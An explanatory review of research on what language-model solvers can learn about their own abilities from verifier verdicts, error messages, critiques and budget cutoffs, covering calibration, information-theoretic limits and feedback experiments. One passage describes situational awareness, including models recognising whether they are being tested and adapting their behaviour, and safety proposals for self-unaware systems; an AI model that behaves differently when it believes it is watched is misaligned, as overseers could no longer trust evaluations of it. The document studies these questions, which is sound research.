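# What an AI Solver Learns About Itself from Verifier Feedback, Rejections and Budget Cutoffs

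## What would it mean for a solver to learn about itself from feedback?

When a language model (the solver) writes a program or proof, something else (the verifier) usually checks whether it is right. The verifier may be a compiler, a set of tests, a proof checker or a second model, and it either accepts the answer or describes what went wrong. This feedback is meant to help get the task done, but a rejection is also information about the solver, which has failed at this kind of task in a particular way. Whether the solver learns something about itself that it can use later is a separate question from whether it fixes the bug.

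Researchers mostly study such loops in code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that checking code takes little effort and gives a clear-cut result, such as whether a program runs.

### One function, three attempts

Suppose a solver has to write a C++ class that cleans up North American phone numbers. Given "+1 (223) 456-7890", the class should return 2234567890, and it should raise an error if the area code or the exchange (the three digits after the area code) begins with 0 or 1. The first attempt does not compile because the solver has given a variable and a function the same name. After receiving the compiler's error message, the solver renames the variable. The second attempt compiles but fails a test because it accepts 2231567890, whose exchange begins with 1. On the third attempt, the solver reasons at length about prefixes, starts rewriting the file and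 hits the operator's limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The output stops mid-line, and the task counts as failed.

Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, built repair exercises around both of these bugs while training the coding model GLM-4.7-Flash. The single episode, including the cutoff at the end, is made up for illustration.

The barest form of feedback is the verdict, accept or reject. Many verifiers grade more finely. Mishra and colleagues run twelve yes-or-no checks on each phone-number program and combine them into one score,

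$$R = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}(2b_k - 1),$$

where $b_k$ is 1 if check $k$ passes and 0 if it fails. Twelve passes give +1, ten give 2/3, and none gives −1. Such a score measures how bad an attempt was and leaves out where it went wrong.

An execution error contains more information. In *ProgramGym* (2026), where agents write scripts that download and compile software, a failed run returns the error output, the relevant part of the log, the previous scripts, a diagnosis and a suggested fix. The agent must read all of this before it edits anything, and the loop stops after four failed attempts.

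A critique is a judgement in ordinary language from a person, another model or the solver itself. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that self-criticism is weakened because a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots that produced the error. Accurate output from a tool avoids that problem, though a model can still attribute the error to the wrong cause.

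Feedback can also be a confidence score. A verifier might return a 30 per cent chance that the program is right, or an operator might show the solver its earlier forecast next to the actual result.

Truncation differs from the other kinds of feedback because it can end an attempt before anything has judged the answer. In the example, the cutoff came before the tests could run, so the failure is not evidence of whether the solver had the prefix rule right. Token limits are only one kind of cutoff. The repair loop in *ExecCritic* (2026) forces a check after forty turns without one and allows at most five revisions. If the fifth still fails, the program running the loop submits whatever patch exists.

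### Through the context or through the weights

The compiler's message in the example enters the solver's context, the text the model reads as it writes. It changes the next attempt but not the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so its effect ends with the session. Tayal and colleagues organise their survey around this difference in persistence between criticism at the time of use, which redirects one episode, and training, which alters every later one. Operators can make the effect of context last longer by saving text between attempts, as *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) did with written reflections on past failures.

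A solver can be trained on rewards without reading any feedback. Mishra and colleagues use a method called GRPO, in which the solver writes many answers to the same prompt (32 in their phone-number run) and the verifier scores each one. The update makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the group provides no training signal. For a broader set of C++ tasks, the team therefore kept only those the solver had passed at the first test round in one, two or three out of four trials. The trainers' files record which tasks lie at the edge of the solver's ability, whether or not the solver has access to those files.

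The routes can combine when text from a context is later used to train the weights. The pipeline behind *InCoder-32B* (2026), a code model for industrial uses, collects whole repair episodes, each with the failed attempt, the tool's output and the corrected solution, and adds them to the training data.

Getting better at first attempts does not guarantee getting better at using feedback. On 26 C++ tasks, the original GLM-4.7-Flash passed 1.9 per cent of first test rounds and fixed 15.7 per cent of its failures after seeing the test output. One fine-tuned version passed 36.5 per cent of first rounds but fixed 15.2 per cent of its failures, which shows no visible gain in the use of feedback. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuned version's prompts contained extra information about the required interfaces, and its remaining failures were presumably harder to fix.

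### What a rejection is about

If the task description never mentioned exchange prefixes, the solver may have learnt a rule about phone numbers from the failed test on 2231567890. It may instead have learnt about the verifier, that this test suite checks prefixes. Or it may have learnt about itself, that it writes the main case and skips the boundary cases. The failure message supports all three readings, and all three lead to the same corrected line of code.

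These lessons differ in where else they would help. The phone rule would help any model given this task, and the fact about the tests would help any model that has to pass them. This solver would also skip boundary cases in a task about calendar dates with a different verifier, so knowing about that habit would help it there, but would not help a model with other habits.

The solver may also have learnt nothing and succeeded on the retry by luck. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested this with three small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed. The models solved 26 cases when given their failed code and facts from the test run, and also 26 when they started afresh with no feedback and the same allowance of new attempts. When they saw the failed code with generic bullet points instead of the facts, they solved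 15 fewer. So the facts helped, but mostly, it seems, by offsetting the harm of rereading bad code. Larger models may well behave differently, but for them too, success after feedback is poor evidence of learning until someone has compared it with a retry without feedback.

İşcan treats a generated program as a conjecture and a failed test as a counterexample to it, but the counterexample is only as good as the expected answers and the machinery that ran the test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed well over a hundred scholarly works on such systems and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) lists five defects in its own test pipeline, each of which had changed a measured result. One put unparseable text into 13.4 per cent of a group of attempts, and another let truncated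 outputs through without warning. A solver that took failures caused by such defects as evidence about itself would have learnt something false.

Mishra and colleagues protect the weights from such errors. When the test machinery breaks, they give the affected sample the average score of the valid samples in its group, so it doesn't push the update in either direction. *ExecCritic* similarly protects the context by giving different feedback for wrong behaviour and invalid runs.

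### From a success rate to knowing what one is

Self-knowledge here means information a solver has and can use about its own success rates, error patterns and limits. There are levels of self-knowledge, and the least a solver could learn from a string of rejections is its success rate on a type of task, for example that it passes about half of them.

A solver that knows which tasks it is likely to fail, or which errors it tends to make, can check for those before it submits. *KnowRL* (2025) defines self-knowledge in a similar way, as the ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, and treats it as a separate problem from estimating uncertainty. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests for self-knowledge by having a model answer a question and then asking, in a new conversation where the model can't see its earlier answer, whether it could answer that question correctly.

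A solver's self-assessment can go out of date because training changes its abilities. Between two of Mishra and colleagues' checkpoints, the later of which was trained on the phone-number task, success on that task rose from one trial in four to all four. Success on Gigasecond, a date-arithmetic exercise, fell from three trials in four to none. Four trials per task is thin evidence, but if the changes are real, a self-assessment that was accurate at the earlier checkpoint would have been wrong about both tasks at the later one.

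A further step is for the solver to learn what kind of system it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "situational awareness" for an AI system's ability to understand what it is, recognise its circumstances (such as whether it is being tested or used for real) and adapt its behaviour accordingly. In one test it describes, a model is given separate instructions for AI and non-AI readers, and testers record which one it follows. In the phone-number example, the cutoff is the most likely clue to what kind of system the solver is, because human programmers do not stop mid-line after a fixed number of word fragments.

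These grades need not come in order. A model can learn from its training text that it is a language model and still be unable to predict which of its programs will fail.

### Calibration and discrimination

To find out whether a solver has a rate or a map, researchers ask it for forecasts and compare them with results. Suppose it gives these before trying six tasks:

| Task | Forecast of success | Result |
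|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | pass |
| B | 90% | pass |
| C | 85% | fail |
| D | 82% | pass |
| E | 68% | fail |
| F | 60% | fail |

The forecasts average 80 per cent and the solver passes half the tasks, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. That is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of success. (Full calibration asks for more than a correct average. Of all the tasks a solver rates at 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should pass, and likewise at every other level.)

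Yet the ranking is good. There are nine ways to pair a pass with a failure, and in eight of them the task that passed had the higher forecast. The exception is D against C. The fraction 8/9, or 0.89, is the solver's discrimination, usually called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models monitor their own thinking, calls the same property metacognitive sensitivity.

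The two measures can vary independently. If a solver's forecasts average 30 points too high, subtracting 30 points from each one corrects the average but leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A solver that succeeds on half its tasks and forecasts 50 per cent for every task also has the right average, but its AUROC is 0.5 because each tie counts as half.

Both matter when a solver chooses which tasks to accept. Suppose each success earns a dollar and each failure costs one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models work on these terms. A task is worth accepting when its chance of success is above one half. Using its original forecasts, the solver accepts all six tasks and earns nothing overall. With the 30 points taken off, it accepts only A to D and earns two dollars.

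The solver needed only its success rate to make the correction, and it can get that from a run of bare verdicts. To improve the ranking, it would have needed to know something about how C differs from D, which is map knowledge. Barkan and colleagues measured both properties on 1,140 Python tasks, asking each model to forecast its success before it attempted each task. Every model they tested, the newest from late 2025, overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

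### Why the question arises

Many researchers want models to know their limits. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that, when evidence conflicts, should say it does not know and refer the case to a clinician. More generally, a model that judges its abilities accurately can abstain or ask for help.

Some proposals for safer AI try to limit what a system knows about itself. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post he describes as preliminary brainstorming, Steven Byrnes proposes a system that predicts the world from a model containing no concept of "me". He reasoned that such a system could hardly try to preserve itself or manipulate anyone. Its designers would mark some variables as knowledge of the world and others as self-knowledge, and keep the two from mixing. Byrnes thought this was incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which an agent represents its own actions.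 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a question-answering system meant to have no situational awareness and no lasting goals.

One could go further and confine a system to a single field, such as mathematics or engineering, leaving the search for errors to separate modules. Those modules are of little use to the solver unless they report its errors back to it. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a system would stay unaware of itself if no feedback loop carried information about it, but doubted that anyone could build one that way. A verifier that returns its findings to the solver creates a feedback loop that carries information about the solver.

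## How much can each kind of feedback reveal?

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a verifier's messages can carry, whatever the solver does with them. If a verifier chooses among F possible messages, one message carries at most log₂ F bits, a bit being the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Accept or reject is a choice between two, so a verdict carries at most one bit, and usually less. When a solver's answers pass at a rate p, the average verdict carries

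$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5 and to about 0.29 at p = 0.05, because a solver that fails nineteen times in twenty can predict the next rejection before it arrives.

More detailed feedback can carry more information. The phone-number program is scored on twelve checks, so its score has thirteen possible values and carries at most 3.7 bits, while a list of which checks passed could carry 12 bits. A critique of a hundred tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in principle carry more than 1,600 bits. Real messages carry far less than these maximums because their parts are predictable from one another. For instance, a program that does not compile fails all twelve checks.

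Training on verdicts seems to provide especially little information by this measure. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens for a single reward, often just pass or fail, whereas in pretraining every token supplies a signal.

### Estimating one's own success rate

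Only part of the information in a verdict is about the solver. The verdict also depends on how hard the task was, on any faults in the verifier, and on luck, since a model that writes with some randomness can pass once and fail the next time.

In a simple case one can work out the split. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes, the tasks are a random draw from one type, and the solver starts with no idea of its success rate θ, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The first verdict then carries a full bit. But a solver that already knew θ would still be unsure of the verdict, by 0.72 bits on average. The part that concerns the success rate is the difference:

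$$1 - \int_0^1 H(\theta)\,d\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits.}$$

Now suppose the solver makes ten attempts and passes three. Bayes' rule turns the flat starting belief into a Beta(4, 8) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷. Its mean is one third, a little above the observed 30 per cent because the flat start counts as one extra success and one extra failure. The distribution is still very wide. Its central 95 per cent runs from 0.11 to 0.61, so the solver's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one task in nine to three in five. Relative to the flat start, the ten verdicts have supplied 0.92 bits about the success rate, and an eleventh would add about 0.06 bits on average.

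Finer distinctions take far more attempts. To tell whether its true rate is 60 or 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, the solver needs about 240 attempts, 230 more than it has had. It needs so many because each verdict provides, on average, only 0.03 bits of evidence for the true rate over the false one. Detecting whether training has raised the rate from 60 to 70 per cent takes even more attempts, because both rates are unknown. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change), it takes about 360 attempts before training and 360 after.

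All these verdicts give an estimate of one success rate, for one type of task. Estimating a separate rate for each of twenty types would take twenty times as many verdicts, unless success on one type helped to predict success on another. An operator with months of logs may have that many, but few solvers see close to that number in one context.

### Error labels and scores

A verifier can also label its rejections by type of mistake. Suppose the seven failures were five mishandled boundary cases, one name clash and one wrong output format. Using a uniform prior again adds one to each count, which gives estimated shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The 95 per cent range for the share of boundary cases runs from 30 to 86 per cent. This estimate is no more precise than that of the success rate, but it is more useful because it shows where to look for mistakes.

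Labels also raise the limit on how much a verdict can reveal. With an acceptance rate of 0.3 and those three shares, a labelled verdict carries 0.88 + 0.7 × 1.37 = 1.84 bits, about twice as much as a bare one. The count still depends on the verifier's list of classes, so it will not show a habit that cuts across them. If all ten tasks had awkward boundaries, the count may reflect the tasks rather than the solver, since any solver might have produced it.

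A score also shows how close an attempt came to passing. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) describes a search in which a model proposed programs for building discrete stand-ins for derivatives. An external verifier accepted 66 of 120 programs when the model could see an archive of past attempts with their full metrics, and 20 when it could not. However, the model did no better when offered the chance to refine a proposal that had just failed (20 of 42 accepted) than when it made a fresh one (25 of 55). The scores seem to have helped by showing which parts of the search space were promising, and that information would be just as useful to a different model.

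### Why a longer critique can carry less

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) measures feedback by the hypotheses a learner can rule out with it. If someone guesses how a coin will land, being told "miss" gives them one bit of information. A message adding that the guess was too optimistic, since the coin seems to favour tails, rules out more hypotheses. A paragraph that restates the failure in other words rules out no more than "miss" does, so length is a poor guide to how informative a critique is.

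A critic that has read only the program and the test output cannot add to the evidence of what happened. It can add knowledge of programming or of the right answer, but that is information about the task, and it can lose information by making mistakes. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 judged 500 proposed solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, where no two connected points may share a colour. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct solutions and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones. Those counts imply that its verdict carried about 0.001 bits about whether a colouring was right, compared with 0.79 bits for a verifier that made no mistakes. GPT-4 did better at checking arithmetic puzzles, where its verdict carried about 0.31 bits out of a possible 0.81.

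Its written critiques were no more reliable. They cited connections that did not exist in the graph and often missed the pair of points that broke the rule. A solver that took such a critique as evidence about its own habits would be relying on details the critic had made up.

Extra detail in feedback can do harm even when the verdict stays the same. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) tested how seven models revised translations after criticism and found that critiques with a lot of supporting detail led to more damage than compact ones.

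### Did GPT-4 use the feedback at all?

The same work by Stechly and colleagues became a standard reference for doubts about feedback. They gave GPT-4 four sets of 100 problems. One set was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and another was graph colouring. The other two were planning problems. In Blocksworld, the solver works out how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems with disguised names.

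After a wrong answer, GPT-4 got a new prompt with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to fifteen rounds. In one condition, GPT-4 criticised its own answers. In the others, a sound verifier, a conventional program that is always right, returned either only a right-or-wrong verdict, the first error, or every error. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without feedback, repeating the original question with no mention of any failure until the sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

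| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verdict only | First error | All errors | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | n/a | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

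With 100 problems, the standard error of a score near 40 per cent is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), about five points, so most of the differences among the sound-verifier columns could be due to chance. Self-critique did worse than a single answer on three of the four sets because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and went on to worse ones.

The resampling columns matter most for self-knowledge. With resampling, GPT-4 was never told that it had failed, so it cannot have learnt anything about itself from failing. Yet on three of the four sets it did about as well as it did with full feedback on its errors. The improvement over a single answer came from more guesses and a verifier that stopped at the right one.

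Blocksworld is a large exception. Naming the first faulty step raised success from 60 to 87 per cent, well above resampling, so GPT-4 evidently did use the content there. In an earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found 37 of 50 plans correct with bare verdicts and 43 of 50 with the first error, and concluded that the level of detail hardly mattered. Fifty plans were too few to support that conclusion, and the later result suggests that detail does matter. Disguising the names removed the benefit, even though the messages were logically equivalent. Perhaps GPT-4 could use error messages about blocks because its training data contained so much text about them.

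### Placebos for feedback

When detailed feedback fails to beat resampling, the solver may have ignored the feedback, or it may have gained from it but lost as much by rereading its failed attempts. To separate these explanations, Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used a placebo. Verma tested coding models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 378 Python tasks, with up to eight retries after each failure. In one group of retries, the model started afresh. In the placebo group, it saw its failed program with a note that the program was wrong. In the third group, it also saw the failing input with the expected and actual output.

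At 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate reached 74.9 per cent with fresh attempts and 68.8 per cent in the other two groups. At 7 billion, all three groups were between 80 and 82 per cent. The real test output gave no measurable improvement over the bare note at any size. Models that saw their old program wrote nearly the same one again in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they started afresh. İşcan also found that rereading bad code did harm, but in those tests real facts did beat a placebo.

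The content of feedback can also change a model's behaviour for the worse. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) reports an auditing task in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Independent attempts succeeded in 59.0 per cent of 144 cases, a loop with dummy feedback in 49.3 per cent, and a loop with real feedback from an external checker in 27.1 per cent. Since real feedback lowered the success rate more than dummy feedback did, the models must have been affected by the content of the messages.

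### What stronger models gain from detail

Small code models and GPT-4 do not represent current systems well. Newer models can gain a great deal from detailed feedback, but the size of the gain depends on what the feedback contains. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields from law to mathematics and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points when it tried to improve its answers unaided. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points, reaching 98.4 per cent within five turns, when it was shown which checklist items it had missed. Seeing a missed item gives the solver some information about itself, but it also reveals part of the marking scheme, which any competent model could use.

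Other gains are more modest. On construction problems in *MathConstruct* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored 60.54 per cent with messages about formatting alone and 66.94 per cent with detailed messages from a correct verifier. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to generate graphs that met a list of constraints. Compared with blind retries, a bare pass or fail raised the quality score by 0.046, three quarters of the total improvement. Naming the type of constraint that had failed, and then giving the exact expected and observed values, added only about 0.008 each, although these steps steeply raise the maximum number of bits the feedback can carry.

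Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further and removed test feedback from two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. On 200 real software bugs, the agents fixed only 1.25 percentage points fewer when they could not run the project's code, a difference that chance could easily explain. One reason is that the feedback was often uninformative. When Claude Code ran code to reproduce a bug, fewer than half of the runs produced anything it could act on. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the agents' failed repairs had passed the tests that the agents chose to run. A test that nearly always passes provides close to zero bits of information, and in these cases the passes wrongly indicated that the repairs worked.

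Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested whether feedback has to concern the solver's own failure to help. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, a labeller assigned one of fourteen error types (at most 3.8 bits), which selected a short set of instructions, such as to lift the object after grasping it. With these instructions, the model recovered within five retries from 85.3 per cent of 252 initial failures, compared with 68.3 per cent with resampling. It recovered from 86.1 per cent both with instructions chosen for a different error and with one fixed set of instructions per task, used regardless of the error.

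So matching the message to the failure brought no detectable benefit, although the data can't rule out an effect of several points in either direction. Most of the gain seems to come from advice about the task, which the model could have used on its first attempt. In a separate run, a prompt with the fixed instructions and a reworded request raised first-attempt success from 19.3 to 36.9 per cent. The fixed instructions did contain some information about the solver, but it came from Aphale and Singh, who chose the instructions by finding the model's most frequent suitable error in earlier runs.

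Matching feedback to the error matters more in some repairs. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent whose pass rate on one task stayed at 0.143 with generic or mismatched feedback but rose to 0.469 with feedback on its actual error. On another task, the error alone helped only sometimes, while a diagnosis of the root cause led to success in all five trials. The evidence covers only two tasks and a handful of trials, but the contrast with the robot arm is plausible. Lifting a cube takes a few standard steps, so almost any reminder helps, whereas fixing an obscure bug requires feedback about that bug.

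### Available and taken up

The bit counts measure how much information is available in a message, but a solver may use almost none of it, even when the message is short and clear. Three rejections settle a four-option multiple-choice question if the solver rules out each rejected answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds on such questions and found that they often kept returning to one or two options they already had reason to exclude.

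The team also compared telling a model only that its answer was wrong with giving it advice from a second model that could see the correct answer. The advice helped a great deal. On competition mathematics, it raised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 73.3 per cent, 26.7 points higher than with bare verdicts. But every model levelled off below what it could have achieved by acting on all the advice. The researchers had another model sort the errors that Claude 3.7 never fixed. Depending on the test, it attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of them to Claude failing to apply clear, accurate advice. Neither high confidence in the original answer nor familiarity with the subject explained the failures.

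*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement. The researchers asked 19 models to write texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count, and after each draft a program gave the model a complete and correct list of the remaining violations. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in the first draft did not explain the gaps among the weaker models, since Llama 3.1 8B still beat three similar-sized or larger models by 42 to 77 points when they all started from identical drafts.

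When the program asked one version of Qwen3 for a revision anywhere from ten words shorter to twenty words longer, the typical revision had the same word count as before. Among the failed attempts at an exact length, 85 per cent contained a draft that matched an earlier one character for character. But the best models use almost all of the feedback on these tasks, so results from weak models are a poor guide to how much a frontier solver can learn from a message.

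Training can also make a model use more of the feedback it receives. *RLEF* (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3.1 models to repair programs over several turns. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 26.2 per cent of a set of competition problems with three independent attempts and 27.4 per cent when it could read test feedback between attempts. After training, the figures were 30.3 and 40.1 per cent. When the researchers replaced the feedback with output from a faulty program for an unrelated problem, the trained model repaired far fewer of its errors.

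## Do models revise their view of themselves after seeing their own failures?

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether a model got the answer right after feedback, which it can do without changing its view of itself. But a failure could also make the model less confident in general, so it expects to pass fewer tasks of every kind. Or the model could learn which tasks it fails and lower its forecasts only for those.

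The solver with the phone-number task could do any of these without the others. It could fix the prefix rule and be just as sure of its next program. It could cut every forecast from 80 to 50 per cent without fixing the bug. Or it could lower its forecasts only for tasks with boundary cases, which would improve both its average forecast and its ranking of tasks (its AUROC). In experiments, models, or at least strong ones, often fix their errors, and some models become less confident in general. But models learn very little from failures in the context about which tasks they fail.

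### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues ran the most direct test. Each model played a contractor and received nine offers in a row to write a Python function, with the same stakes as before (a dollar won or lost). For each offer, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Earlier offers, decisions, programs and results stayed in the context.

To make half the contracts solvable, the team took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got slightly adjusted lists.) Each contract in a sequence of nine came from one list or the other, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and the team ran each pattern once with randomly chosen tasks. Because of this, a run of failures did not help predict whether the next contract would be solvable. A model could learn that it succeeded on about half of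 these tasks, or what the hard ones looked like.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts over time, dropping to about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose slightly, but it kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and its profit stayed close to zero.

As in the earlier example with six tasks, profit can rise while the ranking stays the same. If a model accepts a share *s* of the solvable contracts and a share *u* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

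$$\frac{s-u}{2}.$$

Suppose a model accepts 96 per cent of the solvable contracts and 90 per cent of the others, and makes 3 cents per contract. If it accepts only contracts with higher forecasts, the shares fall to 65 and 35 per cent, and it makes 15 cents. These figures are invented, but both pairs fit a single ranking with an AUROC of about 0.65. The model always had some ability to tell the tasks apart, but wasted it by accepting almost everything.

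Most of the gain in the experiment came this way. Profits rose greatly for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, while their AUROC rose only slightly if at all. Larger models tended to learn more from their results, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50 per cent.

The models' acceptance rate fell much further than their stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. The models' decisions implied cut-offs above the break-even point of 50 per cent, which the models followed almost without exception. If a model's cut-off is 80 per cent and many of its forecasts are just above that, lowering each forecast by five points turns many acceptances into refusals. The same pattern would appear if the stated percentages were inflated and the models based their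 decisions on a lower estimate that they did not state.

Some of the new caution may also be obedience to the instructions, which told each model that accepting a contract and failing meant it had been overconfident and should be more judicious in future. A reminder to reflect on past results came before every new offer. A model that declined a contract never found out whether it would have succeeded, so it could learn less as it became more cautious. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, because a model that reasons first can solve the task before forecasting. Models that reason about their record might do better.

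Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding from other kinds of tasks, where people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done but models struggled to.

### Confidence in the middle of a task

In the contract experiment, each failure came as a clear verdict on a finished program. An agent fixing a bug in a large codebase gets messier evidence, such as error messages, failed commands and tests that pass for the wrong reason. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified and asked for a forecast after every tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers allowed the models up to 70 calls per issue and told them that accurate forecasts mattered more than success.

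The team expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task, but for most models they did not. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the issues they would go on to fix, which helped the ranking, but it also rose gradually on the ones they would not. Most OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks as they progressed. After submission, four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked the issues significantly better than they had at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

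Some newer models lose confidence instead, but don't get better at predicting which attempts will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder software tasks. A second agent built on the same model read the record of each attempt at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through and forecast the result. Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58 to 37 to 17 per cent, while its true success rate was 27 per cent. Its forecasts fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on attempts that failed, so if anything it got worse at telling them apart. GPT-5.2-Codex lost confidence about equally on both. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks that may be chance.

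Comparing how far forecasts fall on successes and on failures is a good way to tell a general loss of confidence from knowledge of which tasks fail. Kaddour and colleagues also made this comparison for a popular remedy, telling the second agent to look for bugs in the finished work before giving a forecast. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts dropped by 11 points on working fixes and 12 on broken ones, so the bug hunt lowered its forecasts without making it better at telling the two apart. The drops were 8 and 16 points for Opus 4.5, and 5 and 18 for Gemini 3 Pro. Those gaps suggest some real insight, but neither was statistically significant.

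### Repeating the call that failed

Part of the trouble may be that a failure in the context, besides informing the model, makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. Most agent programs record a failed tool call word for word, add the error message and ask the model to continue. Verma's small coding models often wrote the same failed program again when they could see it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether a record of a failed call makes the same mistake more likely.

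Let *C* be the context before the attempt, *a* the failed call, *e* the error message and π the probability that the model writes a given text. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, e).$$

A positive gain means the model is less likely to write the failed call again after reading about the failure, as the designers of such programs intend, and a negative gain means it is more likely to.

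To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement *n*, which recorded the call but not how it had gone. That splits the change into two terms:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, n)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, e)}{\pi(a \mid C, a, n)}}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The copying term is the effect of just having the call in the context. The meaning term is the additional effect of seeing that the call failed. It should be strongly negative in a model that learns from the error.

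Gumaan tested six models on calls to simulated office software, such as looking up a contact or creating a calendar entry. The gain was negative for all six. When the models chose among four possible calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When they always wrote their most likely next token, they produced the exact failed call in 19 per cent of cases after the failure and in none before it. Copying accounted for 83 per cent of the damage. The meaning term was small and, on these tasks, slightly positive, perhaps because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again. In a second test on Python programs, the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but copying far outweighed this effect.

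Telling the models not to repeat a failed call did not measurably change these probabilities. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well. The bare note contained no diagnosis, so the benefit evidently came from removing the text of the call.

Gumaan made the failures in these controlled tests by altering correct calls, so that every model faced the same ones. In a free run with one of the models (Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters), 31 per cent of failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Deleting the failures from the record raised this to 80 per cent, because a model that always picks the most likely token does the same thing again in the same context. Blocking the failed text cut the figure to 8 per cent, but the model solved 42 per cent of its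 tasks with or without the block.

### Do larger models do the same?

All of Gumaan's models had 1.7 billion parameters or fewer, and within a family the larger model showed a weaker effect. A line drawn through the six results reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on the estimate.

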